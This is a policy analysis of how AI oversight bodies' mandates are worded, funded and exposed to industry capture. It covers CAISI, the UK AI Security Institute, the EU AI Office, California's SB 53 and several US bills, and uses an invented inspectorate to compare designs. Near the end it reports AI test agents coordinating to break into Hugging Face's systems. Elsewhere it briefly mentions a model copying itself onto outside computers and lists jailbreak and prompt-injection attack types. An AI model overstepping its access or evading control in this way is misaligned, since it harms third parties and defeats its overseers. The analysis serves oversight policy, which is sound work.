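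Suppose the invented AI inspectorate oversees five developers. Under mandate B, it tests their models for cyber, biological and chemical misuse. A legislature could broaden this mandate by adding hazards, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. It could also add industries, such as the hospitals, banks and recruitment firms that use the models.

| Source of influence | Adding hazards | Adding industries |
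|---|---|---|
| Unequal stakes | The same five developers, with more to gain | More lobbies, sometimes with opposing aims |
| Future jobs | Mostly the same employers | More possible employers |
| Information | The developers still hold most of the facts about their models | Users may know about failures that developers don't report |
| Shared outlook | Regular contact with the same people | Contact with people from several industries |
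| Pressure through legislators | The same companies lobby | Several industries lobby, together or against each other |

Adding hazards could even make capture more attractive. Suppose strict regulation costs a developer $10 million a year for each hazard. A friendly inspectorate would save it up to $30 million a year under mandate B, but up to $200 million if the list grew to 20 hazards. The developer could try to influence the same director in either case, but would have a much stronger reason to do so with the longer list.

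However, adding hazards to the mandate may bring the developers new opponents. A child-safety charity has little reason to follow biological testing, but it would watch the inspectorate closely if the mandate covered self-harm. On Weingast's theory, a hazard that many voters care about could do more to prevent capture than several that only specialists understand. Experts on each hazard could also give the inspectors information that doesn't come from the developers.

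Mandate A, the general duty to reduce serious risks from advanced AI, covers many hazards, but the inspectorate would still deal mainly with developers. Its breadth therefore offers little of the protection that Macey and Revesz had in mind, and its vague wording would make favors to developers harder to detect. Bringing in hospitals and banks would help most on questions where they and the developers disagree, such as who must pay when a model gives a patient dangerous advice, and much less if all of them wanted fewer tests.

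## What the mandates of AI oversight bodies say

The bodies that watch frontier AI developers have less tidy mandates than the invented inspectorate. Government departments in the United States and the United Kingdom set up their national bodies without a statute, while the European Union's body is backed by a law. Most of the mandates list hazards and include a phrase that lets someone go beyond the list. They differ in who can do that and in what the body can do when it finds a danger.

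### Two institutes without a statute

The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests advanced AI models for the government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration created the center in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican behind that bill, thinks the center kept many of its functions after the name change.

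The Commerce Department's 2025 statement on the renaming is the closest thing CAISI has to a founding text. It told the center to develop voluntary standards, test models under voluntary agreements with companies, assess foreign AI systems, and help protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules. It also told the center to focus its tests on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave the list open. As Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out, no law sets out these responsibilities, so a commerce secretary could change them with another statement.

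A presidential order of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly prohibits using the framework to require licenses or permits.

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the department for science and technology. Its stated mission was vague: to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The same document also listed more specific tasks for the institute, such as testing advanced models and researching safety.

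In February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the institute would work on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on freedom of speech. Kyle said its work would not change, but he could restate its mandate without a vote in parliament. The institute has no direct regulatory powers, so it relies on developers and other parts of government to act on what it finds.

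### The EU AI Office

The European Union's AI Office has a much wider mandate. The AI Act of 2024 makes the European Commission responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, and the Commission does this through the office. The office is part of the Commission, so the *Meroni* limits on delegation matter less for it than for an outside agency like the European Securities and Markets Authority. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

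The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act's definition covers significant effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", if they arise from the most capable models and can spread widely, but it names no particular hazard. The Act is more precise about which models these duties cover. It presumes that a model is capable enough if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can therefore tell fairly easily whether the duties apply, but will find it harder to tell what it has to prevent.

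A code of practice published in July 2025 fills part of this gap. It names four systemic risks that every company signing its safety chapter must assess:

- **Weapons:** help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks.
- **Cyber offence:** help with attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the use of AI to distort people's beliefs or behavior on a large scale.
- **Loss of control:** people becoming unable to direct, modify or shut down a model.

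Companies that sign must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks their model might create in each of the Act's broad categories, considering past incidents and information from the AI Office. They then analyze the nature and likely sources of each risk and decide which meet the definition of systemic.

This resembles mandate C, the hypothetical list with a procedure for adding hazards, except that developers run the procedure. A developer could conclude that its chatbot's effect on suicidal teenagers isn't a systemic risk and leave it off the list. The AI Office would then have to show that the developer had applied the definition wrongly. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it complies with the Act.

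### California's emergency office

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, gives the governor's Office of Emergency Services a limited role. The office receives reports of critical safety incidents and developers' summaries of certain risk assessments, and must publish an anonymized report each year starting in 2027. The office doesn't test models, and the state's attorney general enforces the law in court.

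The law defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law does not let the office add to this list. Another state department will review each year which models and developers the law should cover, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

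### H.R. 9363, clause by clause

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give CAISI a statutory basis. Obernolte introduced it in June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it 29–0 a week later, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The approved version is the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which replaced the bill's original text, as changed by three amendments.

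The bill would also change the center's name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A clause about the table of contents still uses the old name.

The center's three required activities are to measure risks related to AI systems, "including" national security and economic security risks; to help companies and federal agencies exchange information that could reduce those risks; and to support American leadership in AI.

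The first activity is almost as broad as mandate A, since nearly any harm from AI is a risk related to AI systems. But it is more achievable because the center has to measure the risks rather than reduce them. In the June 16 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the third activity was to "ensure" American leadership, which no small testing office could do. The committee changed this to supporting activities that would ensure it. The goal could still conflict with the first activity if the center found a serious fault in an American model and publishing it would help a foreign competitor.

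**Security threats.** The director's first duty is to evaluate and improve security measures for the AI systems the bill covers, and to "seek to reduce any risk of misuse". The bill lists seven threats:

- **Model serialization attacks:** hiding harmful code in the file that stores a model.
- **Model tampering:** altering a model without permission.
- **Data leakage:** exposing private information through a model.
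- **Adversarial prompt injection:** hiding instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email.
- **Model extraction:** copying a model, for instance by asking it a huge number of questions and training another on the answers.
- **Model jailbreaks:** wording a request so that a model ignores its safety rules.
- **Supply chain attacks:** corrupting software or data that a developer gets from somebody else.

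The list is precise, but it follows the word "including", so the threats are examples of a wider duty. Most of them involve people attacking or misusing a model, and none clearly describes a model that causes harm without anyone telling it to.

**Voluntary testing.** The director must set up a process through which companies can agree to have their systems tested for risks to national or economic security, including cybersecurity risks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. In the House Science Committee's *Amendment to the Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), Rep. George Whitesides added autonomous AI research, in which AI systems do the work of developing AI. The center has to test for this only "as considered practicable and appropriate", so testing for a listed hazard can be optional.

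The director must evaluate covered systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, a legal category that includes China. The director must also evaluate security flaws and malign foreign activity that result from AI and, under the bill's first catch-all clause, "any relevant artificial intelligence system, as determined by the Director".

**Standards.** The center must help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards for testing and security. Rep. Bill Foster's amendment added the testing of AI agents, which act on their own to reach a goal the user has set, and Rep. Valerie Foushee's added work on making AI systems easier to explain and interpret. A catch-all clause extends the duty to any other matter about a covered system that the director thinks appropriate. The June 16 draft also required the director to publish the standards. Outsiders could easily have checked compliance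 with that requirement, but the committee dropped it.

The director must also assess whether companies adopt the standards, compare American and foreign AI, and track how much AI contributes to scientific breakthroughs. The last catch-all clause covers "any other action" the director considers necessary for the center's activities. Those activities include measuring risks in general, so the clause excludes very little.

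Many of these duties apply to "covered" AI systems, a term the director would have 180 days to define. The definition must identify systems with implications for national or economic security, and the director must coordinate it with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and the federal cybersecurity agency.

The June 16 draft used the phrase "covered frontier system". Without the word "frontier", the director could include a small, specialized model, such as one that designs proteins, if it posed a security risk. But companies can't tell from the bill which systems it covers, and a later director could change the definition.

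The bill gives the director no power to regulate or enforce. Information that a company provides stays secret unless the company agrees to release it, and no government may use that information to regulate the activity it concerns. The director may publish evaluations but doesn't have to. The director would depend largely on persuading others to act on a dangerous model. The bill makes this somewhat easier by guaranteeing the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy.

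Each year the commerce secretary must send two congressional committees a report on the center's budget, new AI capabilities that affect security, and "any goals, priorities, and metrics" for the center's work. In Bovens's terms, the committees are a forum that could question the center about its conduct. But the word "any" suggests that the secretary could report having no metrics. The bill also doesn't require a specific number of tests, so the committees could count the evaluations but would have no required total to compare them with, as under mandate A.

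The section would expire five years after enactment. CAISI has operated without a statute from the start, so a commerce secretary could presumably keep it open past that date and go back to setting its mandate by announcement.

Suppose three people ask the center for help under this bill. A biologist wants it to check whether a model helps people make pathogens, a risk the bill names. A researcher who has seen a model copy itself onto outside computers has a weaker case, because the bill doesn't mention loss of control. A parent worried about chatbots and self-harm would find nothing in the bill about children. An amendment that Foushee withdrew would have added model misalignment, model sabotage and child safety. The director could probably take up the researcher's and parent's requests under the catch-all clauses, but could also refuse them. The biologist's request might fail too, because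 the bill requires evaluations without specifying which models or how many.

The Senate's own bill to put CAISI into law, the Future of AI Innovation Act, has a longer and more varied list of tasks, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. The list includes prize competitions, standards for marking AI-generated content, and at least 20 public datasets. Obernolte and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, borrowed text from the Senate bill for the Great American AI Act, a large draft package described in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

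### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced another part of that package as a separate bill in July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could make binding rules for developers. The bill defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as California's law, with the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Its definition also covers help with cyber weapons, and it counts help with any weapon only if that help isn't publicly available.

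This list has no "including" before it and no catch-all clause after it, so the definition covers only what is listed. A risk that a model will help terrorists kill 40 people in one attack would be outside the definition unless the attack could also injure enough others or destroy enough property. A risk of 60 suicides linked to one chatbot would also be outside it, because the suicides wouldn't be a single incident and encouraging self-harm isn't among the listed kinds of conduct.

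The bill also sets numerical thresholds for the models and companies it covers. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The heaviest duties apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

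The bill is much vaguer about how safe a model has to be. The largest developers would have to hire licensed private assessors, who would judge whether the developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Roughly, a model passes if:

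expected benefit > probability of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe

The bill lists hazards precisely but sets a vague standard for dealing with them. Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $500 billion. If the probability of catastrophe is 1%, the expected cost is $5 billion and the model passes. At 5%, the expected cost is $25 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities well enough to tell 1% from 5%, so two honest assessors could reach opposite conclusions.

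The bill sets tighter limits on emergency powers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding in writing that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would expire after 90 days unless the secretary made a fresh finding, and the secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The secretary could also issue a 45-day provisional order based on a preliminary finding. These limits resemble the conditions that persuaded the EU's Court of Justice to accept the power to ban short selling.

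### What has moved since the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. Bills that Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse, so the sponsors of H.R. 9363 and the FRONTIER Act may have to reintroduce them. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for rules on frontier models, but warns that divided government makes the content and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

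Trahan is already rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. The July version would stop states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties for catastrophic AI risks, a provision its sponsors aimed at laws like California's. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Whitesides's amendment added much the same subject to H.R. 9363 in June, so lawmakers have been extending these lists before any of them became law.

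A newer bill would give the National Security Agency (NSA), the U.S. electronic intelligence agency, a much narrower job. Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release, and the agency would look for capabilities that enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing a model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline, so a shortage of inspectors would favor developers.

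House Republicans have proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board would investigate the causes of major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI, and recommend ways to prevent them, but it would have no power to regulate. The bill limits the board's discretion by requiring a majority vote before each investigation and published criteria for choosing cases.

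Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October for addressing "catastrophic" AI risks. That word sets a minimum size of harm but doesn't identify a hazard. The FRONTIER Act also uses the word, but defines it precisely. Senator Mark Warner's Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act, introduced in July, concerns the energy and water that data centers use, so it wouldn't give anyone a mandate over AI models.

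Congress hasn't settled which committees will oversee AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

### Who can extend the list

The table compares the mandates by breadth, wording and who can go beyond the named hazards.

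| Mandate | Status in December 2026 | Hazards named | Who can go beyond them | Breadth and wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI today | Operating without a statute | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, as examples | The commerce secretary | Broad and vague |
| CAISI under H.R. 9363 | Approved by a House committee | Seven security threats; cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; autonomous AI research | The center's director | Broad, with precise examples and vague catch-all clauses |
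| UK AI Security Institute | Operating without a statute | Weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, as examples | Ministers | Broad and vague |
| EU AI Office | In force under the AI Act | Four in the code of practice | Developers first, subject to the Commission's supervision | Very broad; vague about risks, precise about computing power |
| California Office of Emergency Services | In force under SB 53 | Help with weapons, autonomous crime and evading control, above a set level of harm | The state legislature | Narrow and precise |
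| Under Secretary under the FRONTIER Act | Introduced, with a revision under way | Nearly the same as California's, plus cyber weapons | Congress | Narrow list of hazards; vague standard of safety |

Four of the six mandates are open-ended lists. The open-endedness matters most for CAISI and the UK institute, where the officials who choose the work can also change the list. The director under H.R. 9363 would have slightly less freedom, because the statute would still require some work on the named risks.

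The two closed lists are in laws that would let officials penalize developers, while CAISI and the UK institute can only test and advise. Developers have little reason to fight a phrase like "any relevant artificial intelligence system" when CAISI can't order them to do anything, and much more reason when a violation could cost them $1 million a day, as under the FRONTIER Act. The European Union is an exception, because the Commission can fine developers and withdraw models under a very broad definition of risk. Six mandates are too few to establish a rule, and all of them are recent. But if Congress gave CAISI enforcement powers, developers would probably demand a narrower list first.

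## How AI oversight bodies fare, and what designs follow

An open-ended list gives whoever runs the agency wide discretion, and CAISI's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*), and NIST's director has been acting head since then. The center also has another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but most of the evidence about it dates from its time as CAISI.

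### What the institutes publish about their results

When NIST announced new testing agreements with developers, it reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. This figure doesn't show how many models CAISI tested, since 40 evaluations could mean 40 models checked for one hazard each or about 13 models checked for three. It also doesn't show what the evaluators found, whether developers fixed any problems, or how many important models CAISI never tested.

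The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) comes closer to measuring risk. It compared two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 10 minutes to get around the older model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than 7 hours to get around the newer model's. But this comparison measures how well developers protect their models, which might have improved even if the institute had not existed.

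Company documents are better evidence of what the institute contributes. According to Transformer, the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published with some of their 2026 models list multiple vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. A developer that learns of a vulnerability before release has a chance to fix it. However, companies choose what to put in these documents, and CAISI may have found problems that it reported only in private. The lists also don't show how many vulnerabilities the testers missed.

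The wording of the two mandates probably doesn't explain the difference, since neither body has a statute and both work from open-ended lists. The UK institute has more than three times as many staff.

The public has also seen less of CAISI's work since June 2026. Administration officials told the center to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the president's June 2 order on AI security, according to unnamed sources in a *Wall Street Journal* story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks.

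The pause wasn't complete. In July CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A letter from Rep. Ro Khanna (2026) quotes the assessment's finding that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. CAISI's NIST web page also lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, which came out on June 16. If this is the pattern, Americans can read their government's findings about foreign models but not about the American models that most of them use.

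Some secrecy is reasonable, because hackers could use a detailed account of how a model aids hacking. But the center could publish how many models it tested for each hazard, how many serious problems it found and how many the developers had fixed, without describing the problems. H.R. 9363 would let the director decide whether to publish evaluations.

For a body that can only advise, it also matters whether anyone takes the advice. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them in 2026. Transformer found that the results had little influence on the decision, which officials and business leaders close to the president fought over. A scorecard could show that the center tested the models on time and found the right problems without showing that its work had little effect.

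### Budgets and questions from Congress

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress provided "up to" $10 million for the center but "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research. A $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, brought the center's 2026 funding to about $15 million.

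| Funding for the center | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | Up to $10 million |
| 2026 funding including the loan | About $15 million |
| H.R. 9363, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| Draft Great American AI Act, fiscal 2027 to 2029 | $100 million |

An AP story carried by ABC News puts the UK institute's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. Both ratios would be consistent with a British budget of $80 million to $90 million if Transformer included the loan in CAISI's funding.

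The $20 million in H.R. 9363 comes from a procedural limit on new spending rather than an estimate of what the work costs. Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the amount insufficient and offered, but then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call reports that he conceded nobody could yet know how much the center needs. FedScoop reported that the draft package still includes the larger figure. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte hoped in November to pass a summer AI bill, with the same $100 million a year, before the new Congress meets on January 3.

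An authorization of this kind doesn't provide money, which takes a separate appropriation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the fiscal 2027 spending bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but has no figure for the center.

A precise mandate would make the cost easier to estimate. Suppose the invented AI inspectorate tests 12 new models a year, and each test for one hazard costs $200,000. Its tests under mandate B would cost:

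12 models × 3 hazards × $200,000 = $7.2 million

With five hazards the cost would be $12 million. Legislators could argue about the price of a test, but they would know what they were funding. Nobody can do this calculation for mandate A, or for H.R. 9363, which doesn't set the number of evaluations.

More money might not be enough to hire the staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House Science Committee in July that the experts CAISI needs can easily earn more in the private sector. H.R. 9363 would let the commerce secretary bypass the usual hiring and pay limits for up to 15 technical experts. Obernolte also proposed removing this cap, but withdrew that amendment too.

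Members of both parties have questioned the administration about the center. In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let the center resume publishing its research, in a letter reproduced in his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In August, a group of Democratic senators asked how the administration assesses frontier models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). Also in August, Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked the commerce secretary why the center had lost two directors and stopped publishing reports.

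Khanna gave the secretary a deadline of September 1, but a member of the minority usually can't force an official to answer. In Bovens's terms, Khanna could ask questions and pass judgment but impose few consequences. Democratic committee chairs will be able to issue subpoenas from January, and Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey suggesting there will be many. Even then, a committee reviewing the center's work in 2026 would have to question at least three people who ran it at different times.

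The White House may be gaining more control over the center. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften findings to please the industry, while others think closer ties could bring the center more attention and money. No statute specifies whom the center must answer to, so members of Congress can object to the arrangement but can't cite a law it breaks.

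H.R. 9363 would give two committees a yearly report on the center, but the committee's text doesn't require an outside audit of the center. Other proposals call for audits of developers. Cybersecurity Dive reports, for example, that the draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI certify private organizations to check whether large developers comply with transparency rules. Congress would then need a way to check how well CAISI chose the auditors.

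### What the committee added in June

The House Science Committee's June 2026 session is a useful test of mission creep because members expanded the center's work in public. They added standards for AI agents, research on interpretability (explaining how models reach their answers), and trends in AI systems that do AI research. The interpretability amendment was a smaller change than the other two because the text already mentioned interpretability as a subject for standards. Rep. Valerie Foushee withdrew an amendment that would have added child safety assessments.

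If the bill became law, the new work would not be mission creep in the strict sense, because Congress would have authorized it. But the committee left the center's funding at $20 million a year and kept the cap on experts. Obernolte had argued that the center already had too many responsibilities for that amount.

NIST would get other new work as well. Seven of the ten bills the committee approved that day would give the agency tasks, according to the House Science Committee. Their subjects include data for training AI, the energy and water that data centers use, ways of detecting AI-generated images, and a voluntary system for reporting AI flaws. Congress hasn't passed these bills, so nobody can tell whether the extra tasks would harm the original one. If they did, it would be because lawmakers added duties faster than money, as happened with disability claims at the Social Security Administration,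 not because officials stretched their mandate.

CAISI may also have neglected a task. In its AI Action Plan, the administration told the center to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna cites a report that the center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered this. If so, critics would struggle to prove that it broke its instructions, because "as appropriate" leaves the decision to publish with the administration.

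### How AI companies influence their overseers

Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how industry might capture it. Experts in 15 of the interviews mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems policymakers pay attention to), and experts in 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favored some goals over others. The study is a good guide to where to look for capture, but expert interviews don't prove that companies changed a particular policy.

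AI companies have spent millions of dollars on lobbyists, advertisements and events in Washington, and industry political groups were spending tens of millions on the 2026 elections, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a *Wall Street Journal* story published by Hindustan Times. OpenAI and other companies have publicly welcomed oversight while at times privately warning against rules they considered too burdensome. But Anthropic often favors stricter regulation than the others do, and the political groups have sometimes canceled each other out.

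Most of the large companies seem happy with a center that tests models but can't give orders. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all endorsed a 2024 bill to put the center into law, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). By August 2026, OpenAI was asking policymakers to increase the center's funding. The companies may want skilled government testers to find faults before criminals do. They may also hope that a voluntary center will make binding rules seem unnecessary. Campaigners for stricter safety rules endorsed the 2024 bill too, so industry support alone is weak evidence of capture.

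Voluntary access gives developers more direct influence. CAISI can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and a center that publishes embarrassing findings may not get the next model. H.R. 9363 wouldn't change this. NIST has also made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for testing, so it has to stay on good terms with companies while looking for faults in their models.

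Consultation is a smaller concern. The committee's version of H.R. 9363 requires the director to "seek to consult" the private sector, including small businesses, academics and nonprofits, and separately requires consultation with developers on research into measuring what AI can do. It contains no duty to consult developers before publishing standards. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so a center that never consulted them would run worse tests. A published record of who met the director, and what they asked for, would make undue influence easier to detect.

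CAISI also hires from the companies it tests. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead an OpenAI team that worked on making models behave as intended. Burns came from Anthropic, and Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns partly out of hostility to that company. The removal is closer to political interference than to capture. Kratsios wants experts to join the government for "tours of duty", which implies that many will go back to the industry. A long ban on returning would protect the center from officials hoping for an industry job, but so few people are qualified that it might also leave the center without testers.

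Companies may be able to get what they want from the president's advisers without influencing the oversight body. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, at least one White House official pushed for terms friendlier to industry, and business leaders took part in the argument. If companies can bypass CAISI in this way, giving it a better mandate won't prevent capture.

The center would still depend on a few developers if more AI hazards were added to its list. Suppose CAISI wants to test 12 new models for each hazard, and a company that makes three of them refuses to take part. The center loses a quarter of its tests, whether it covers three hazards or five. It would need access to the same companies' models or knowledge for all the subjects the committee added in June. The bill for a voluntary system of flaw reports could do more to reduce this dependence, because hospitals, banks and ordinary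 users could report problems that a developer had kept to itself.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing coordinated with one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that provides AI models and software tools. The day after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role, Obernolte called the incident a loss of control and cited it as a reason to strengthen CAISI. In September, Senator Josh Hawley told OpenAI that the disaster management subcommittee he leads was investigating.

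If the invented inspectorate had existed at the time, it could have used mandate A, the duty to reduce serious risks, to examine how OpenAI kept its test agents away from other companies' systems. But nothing would have required it to, and in the spring of 2026 its director might reasonably have been more worried about biological weapons. It might also have needed OpenAI's permission, because it has a right to obtain new models but no stated right to inspect a developer's own tests.

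The inspectorate could have started an investigation on the day of the break-in. A parliamentary committee could later ask why it had not looked at containment earlier. The director would answer that other risks had seemed more serious, and the committee would have to decide whether that judgment was sensible at the time. A record of the inspectorate's January priorities, and the reasons for them, would help the committee avoid judging the decision by hindsight.

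Mandate B would have required a test for cyber misuse, and a good test might have shown that the model was skilled at breaking into company networks. OpenAI could then have tightened its precautions. But developers test models long before they release them, and the inspectors might not have received this one in time. They would also have been checking whether criminals could misuse the model, not whether OpenAI could keep control of it.

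After the incident, inspectors under mandate B could have retested the model's hacking ability and described it in their yearly report. Lawyers would have argued over whether the mandate let the inspectors investigate OpenAI's precautions. The committee's scorecard would have been clear but misleading, because the inspectorate could have completed all 36 tests and found every hidden danger in the outside team's check without having any duty to examine the problem that led to the break-in.

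Under mandate C, the result would have depended on whether somebody had already proposed loss of control as a fourth hazard. There was time to do so, because the EU's code of practice had listed this risk a year earlier and California's law had covered models that evade control since January.

If nobody had proposed adding loss of control as a hazard, the break-in would have been reason enough to add it. With a 90-day deadline for decisions, the inspectorate could have done so by late October. Without an enforceable deadline, the process could drag on, as it did when EPA took more than a decade to add a solvent to its list of air pollutants. The committee could judge the inspectorate on its tests and on how it had handled proposals. If an expert had proposed loss of control in 2025 and received no answer, the committee could see that from the dates.

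The incident also exposes a weakness in rules that apply only when a company releases a model. Gottheimer's bill, for example, would require developers to give the NSA access to a model before its first release, MeriTalk reports. That could be too late if the model causes harm during testing. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to extend the inspectors' right of access to models in development, whichever mandate it chose.

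### The price of each design

No country has compared these designs in practice for AI, so the arguments for each rely on experience with other agencies and on reasoning about drawbacks. The invented inspectorate makes some of those drawbacks easier to see.

**A list with a set procedure for additions** combines checkable duties with a way to respond to new hazards. Anyone with evidence could propose a hazard, and the inspectorate would have to accept or reject it by a deadline. Reviewing proposals would take expert time. If the inspectorate had 15 experts and received ten proposals a year, each occupying two experts for a month, the reviews would take 20 expert-months, or 11% of the experts' time.

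Each addition also makes more work. With 12 new models a year, two more hazards would raise the number of tests from 36 to 60. If the budget stayed the same, the inspectors would have 40% less to spend on each test. A legislature could require a cost estimate with each addition. The procedure should also allow the inspectorate to remove hazards that no longer need testing. The inspectorate should have to publish its reasons for each removal, because otherwise an industry could quietly get hazards taken off the list.

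Scoring inspectors separately on each hazard can reveal a serious weakness that one overall score would hide. Suppose an outside team hides 20 dangers and the inspectors find 18 of them: all eight cyber dangers, all seven chemical ones and only three of the five biological ones. With separate results, the committee would know to ask about the biological dangers.

Small samples can also mislead. Inspectors who normally find 90% of biological dangers would still find three or fewer out of five about 8% of the time by chance. Hiding 20 dangers for every hazard would give a fairer result, but the outside team would have to prepare 60 altered models instead of 20. Separate metrics could also burden developers if each required its own paperwork. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns in its comments on Senator Cantwell's AI framework that detailed disclosure rules can hurt small companies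 and entrench large ones. The inspectorate could reduce this burden by collecting most of the figures from its own tests.

**A reserved budget for unlisted hazards.** The inspectorate could spend a fixed share of its budget on hazards not on the list. Its staff could have used that money to ask how developers contain their test agents. At 10%, the reserve would be $2 million of the $20 million in H.R. 9363. If the inspectorate paid for the reserve by cutting tests, it would run about 32 tests a year instead of 36.

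Much of this work would find nothing, and legislators looking for savings would be tempted to cut it. The law would therefore have to set a minimum for the reserve, using wording like the "no less than" that protects NIST's AI research. A short yearly report on what the staff investigated and which findings led to a proposed new hazard would let the committee check that they hadn't spent the money on routine work.

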